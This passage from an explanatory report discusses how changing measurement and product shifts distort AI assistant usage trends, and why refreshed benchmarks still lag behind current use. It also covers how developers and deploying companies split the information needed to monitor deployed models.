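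New categories or methods can make an old trend look different. In September 2025, OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming published a study of 1.5 million conversations. According to UNU's summary of the figures, information-seeking rose from 14% to 24% of use. A year later, Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Data* a share of about one in five and a smaller increase than the earlier data had shown. The difference may reflect another change in use or a change in measurement. Where its privacy rules allow, a team should keep a set of old conversations and reclassify them whenever it changes its method, to see how much the new method alters the results.

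A use can also appear to decline when it has only moved to another product. Coding help is down to 4.6% of ChatGPT requests from consumer accounts, but OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) explains that these data leave out Codex, the company's coding agent, as well as business and education accounts. Anthropic found that coding was moving from its chat service to its coding agent and to other software that calls its models. A team that retired its coding tests because of the consumer figures would be making a serious mistake.

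### Refreshed benchmarks

Benchmark makers regularly replace their questions for two good reasons. Questions and answers leak onto the internet and into training data, so a model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. New questions solve this problem until they leak too. Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning the best models all score close to 100%, and harder questions are then needed to distinguish them.

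Neither change makes the benchmark match current use. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions had 340 about writing in 2024 because writing made up 34% of requests. If its makers replace every question each month but keep the proportions, it will still have 340 writing questions when writing falls to 21% of requests. Reweighting the results would correct that, but it wouldn't make up for having no questions about a new use, such as image requests.

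In *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, Wang (2026) used a language model to classify 14,767 papers that introduced or updated benchmarks. The share that tested agents rose from 9.0% in the first eight months of 2024 to 28.3% in the same months of 2026, so researchers are responding to new kinds of use. But about 95% of the papers used fixed sets of tasks in both periods, and the share that generated new questions during testing rose only from 6.7% to 7.5%. Some fixed sets will have later editions, so these figures don't show how often benchmark makers update them.

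About half of the recent papers used material written by AI models, and 40% used a model as a grader. Wang asks whether this adds independent evidence or repeats the models' own blind spots. When use has changed, a model asked for new questions may still write about familiar uses. Benchmark makers could reduce this risk by starting from recent data on how people use assistants. Such data are becoming public, including OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), which covers 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. However, that list of activities is also fixed and covers only work.

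### The pace of change and who can see it

In Rao and colleagues' report for NIST, workshop participants said that suppliers released new features quickly, and that their organisations struggled to check whether each one fitted their policies before they started using it. They also asked how to keep technical and policy documents up to date with the product. Human review becomes harder as more people use a system, and one paper the report cites warns that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. A company that uses an assistant should therefore revise its specification whenever a new feature is released, and keep the feature switched off until someone has reviewed it.

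Neither a model's developer nor the company that deploys it has all the information needed for a specification. The developer knows how it tested the model, but often learns how customers use it only if those customers monitor their use and report back. The deploying company knows its own users but can't inspect the model or its training data. Employees may also use an assistant through personal accounts, in which case the developer has logs of work that the employer doesn't know about. Rao and colleagues add that privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent companies from sharing logs, and that much of the relevant information is a trade secret.

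The developer of a downloadable model may have no logs of its use. Workshop participants described these models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A developer that finds a dangerous use after release can publish a warning or a better version, but people can keep running the old one. The developer therefore has more reason to test broadly for hazards before release, including those that arise when users modify the model.

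Where logs exist, a deploying company could cluster its own conversations and send the developer only the names and sizes of the clusters. This would work well for a large bank. But a firm with 2,000 conversations a month would lose every use that made up less than 2.5% of them if it dropped clusters of fewer than 50, so small firms would need to pool their data through a third party they all trust.
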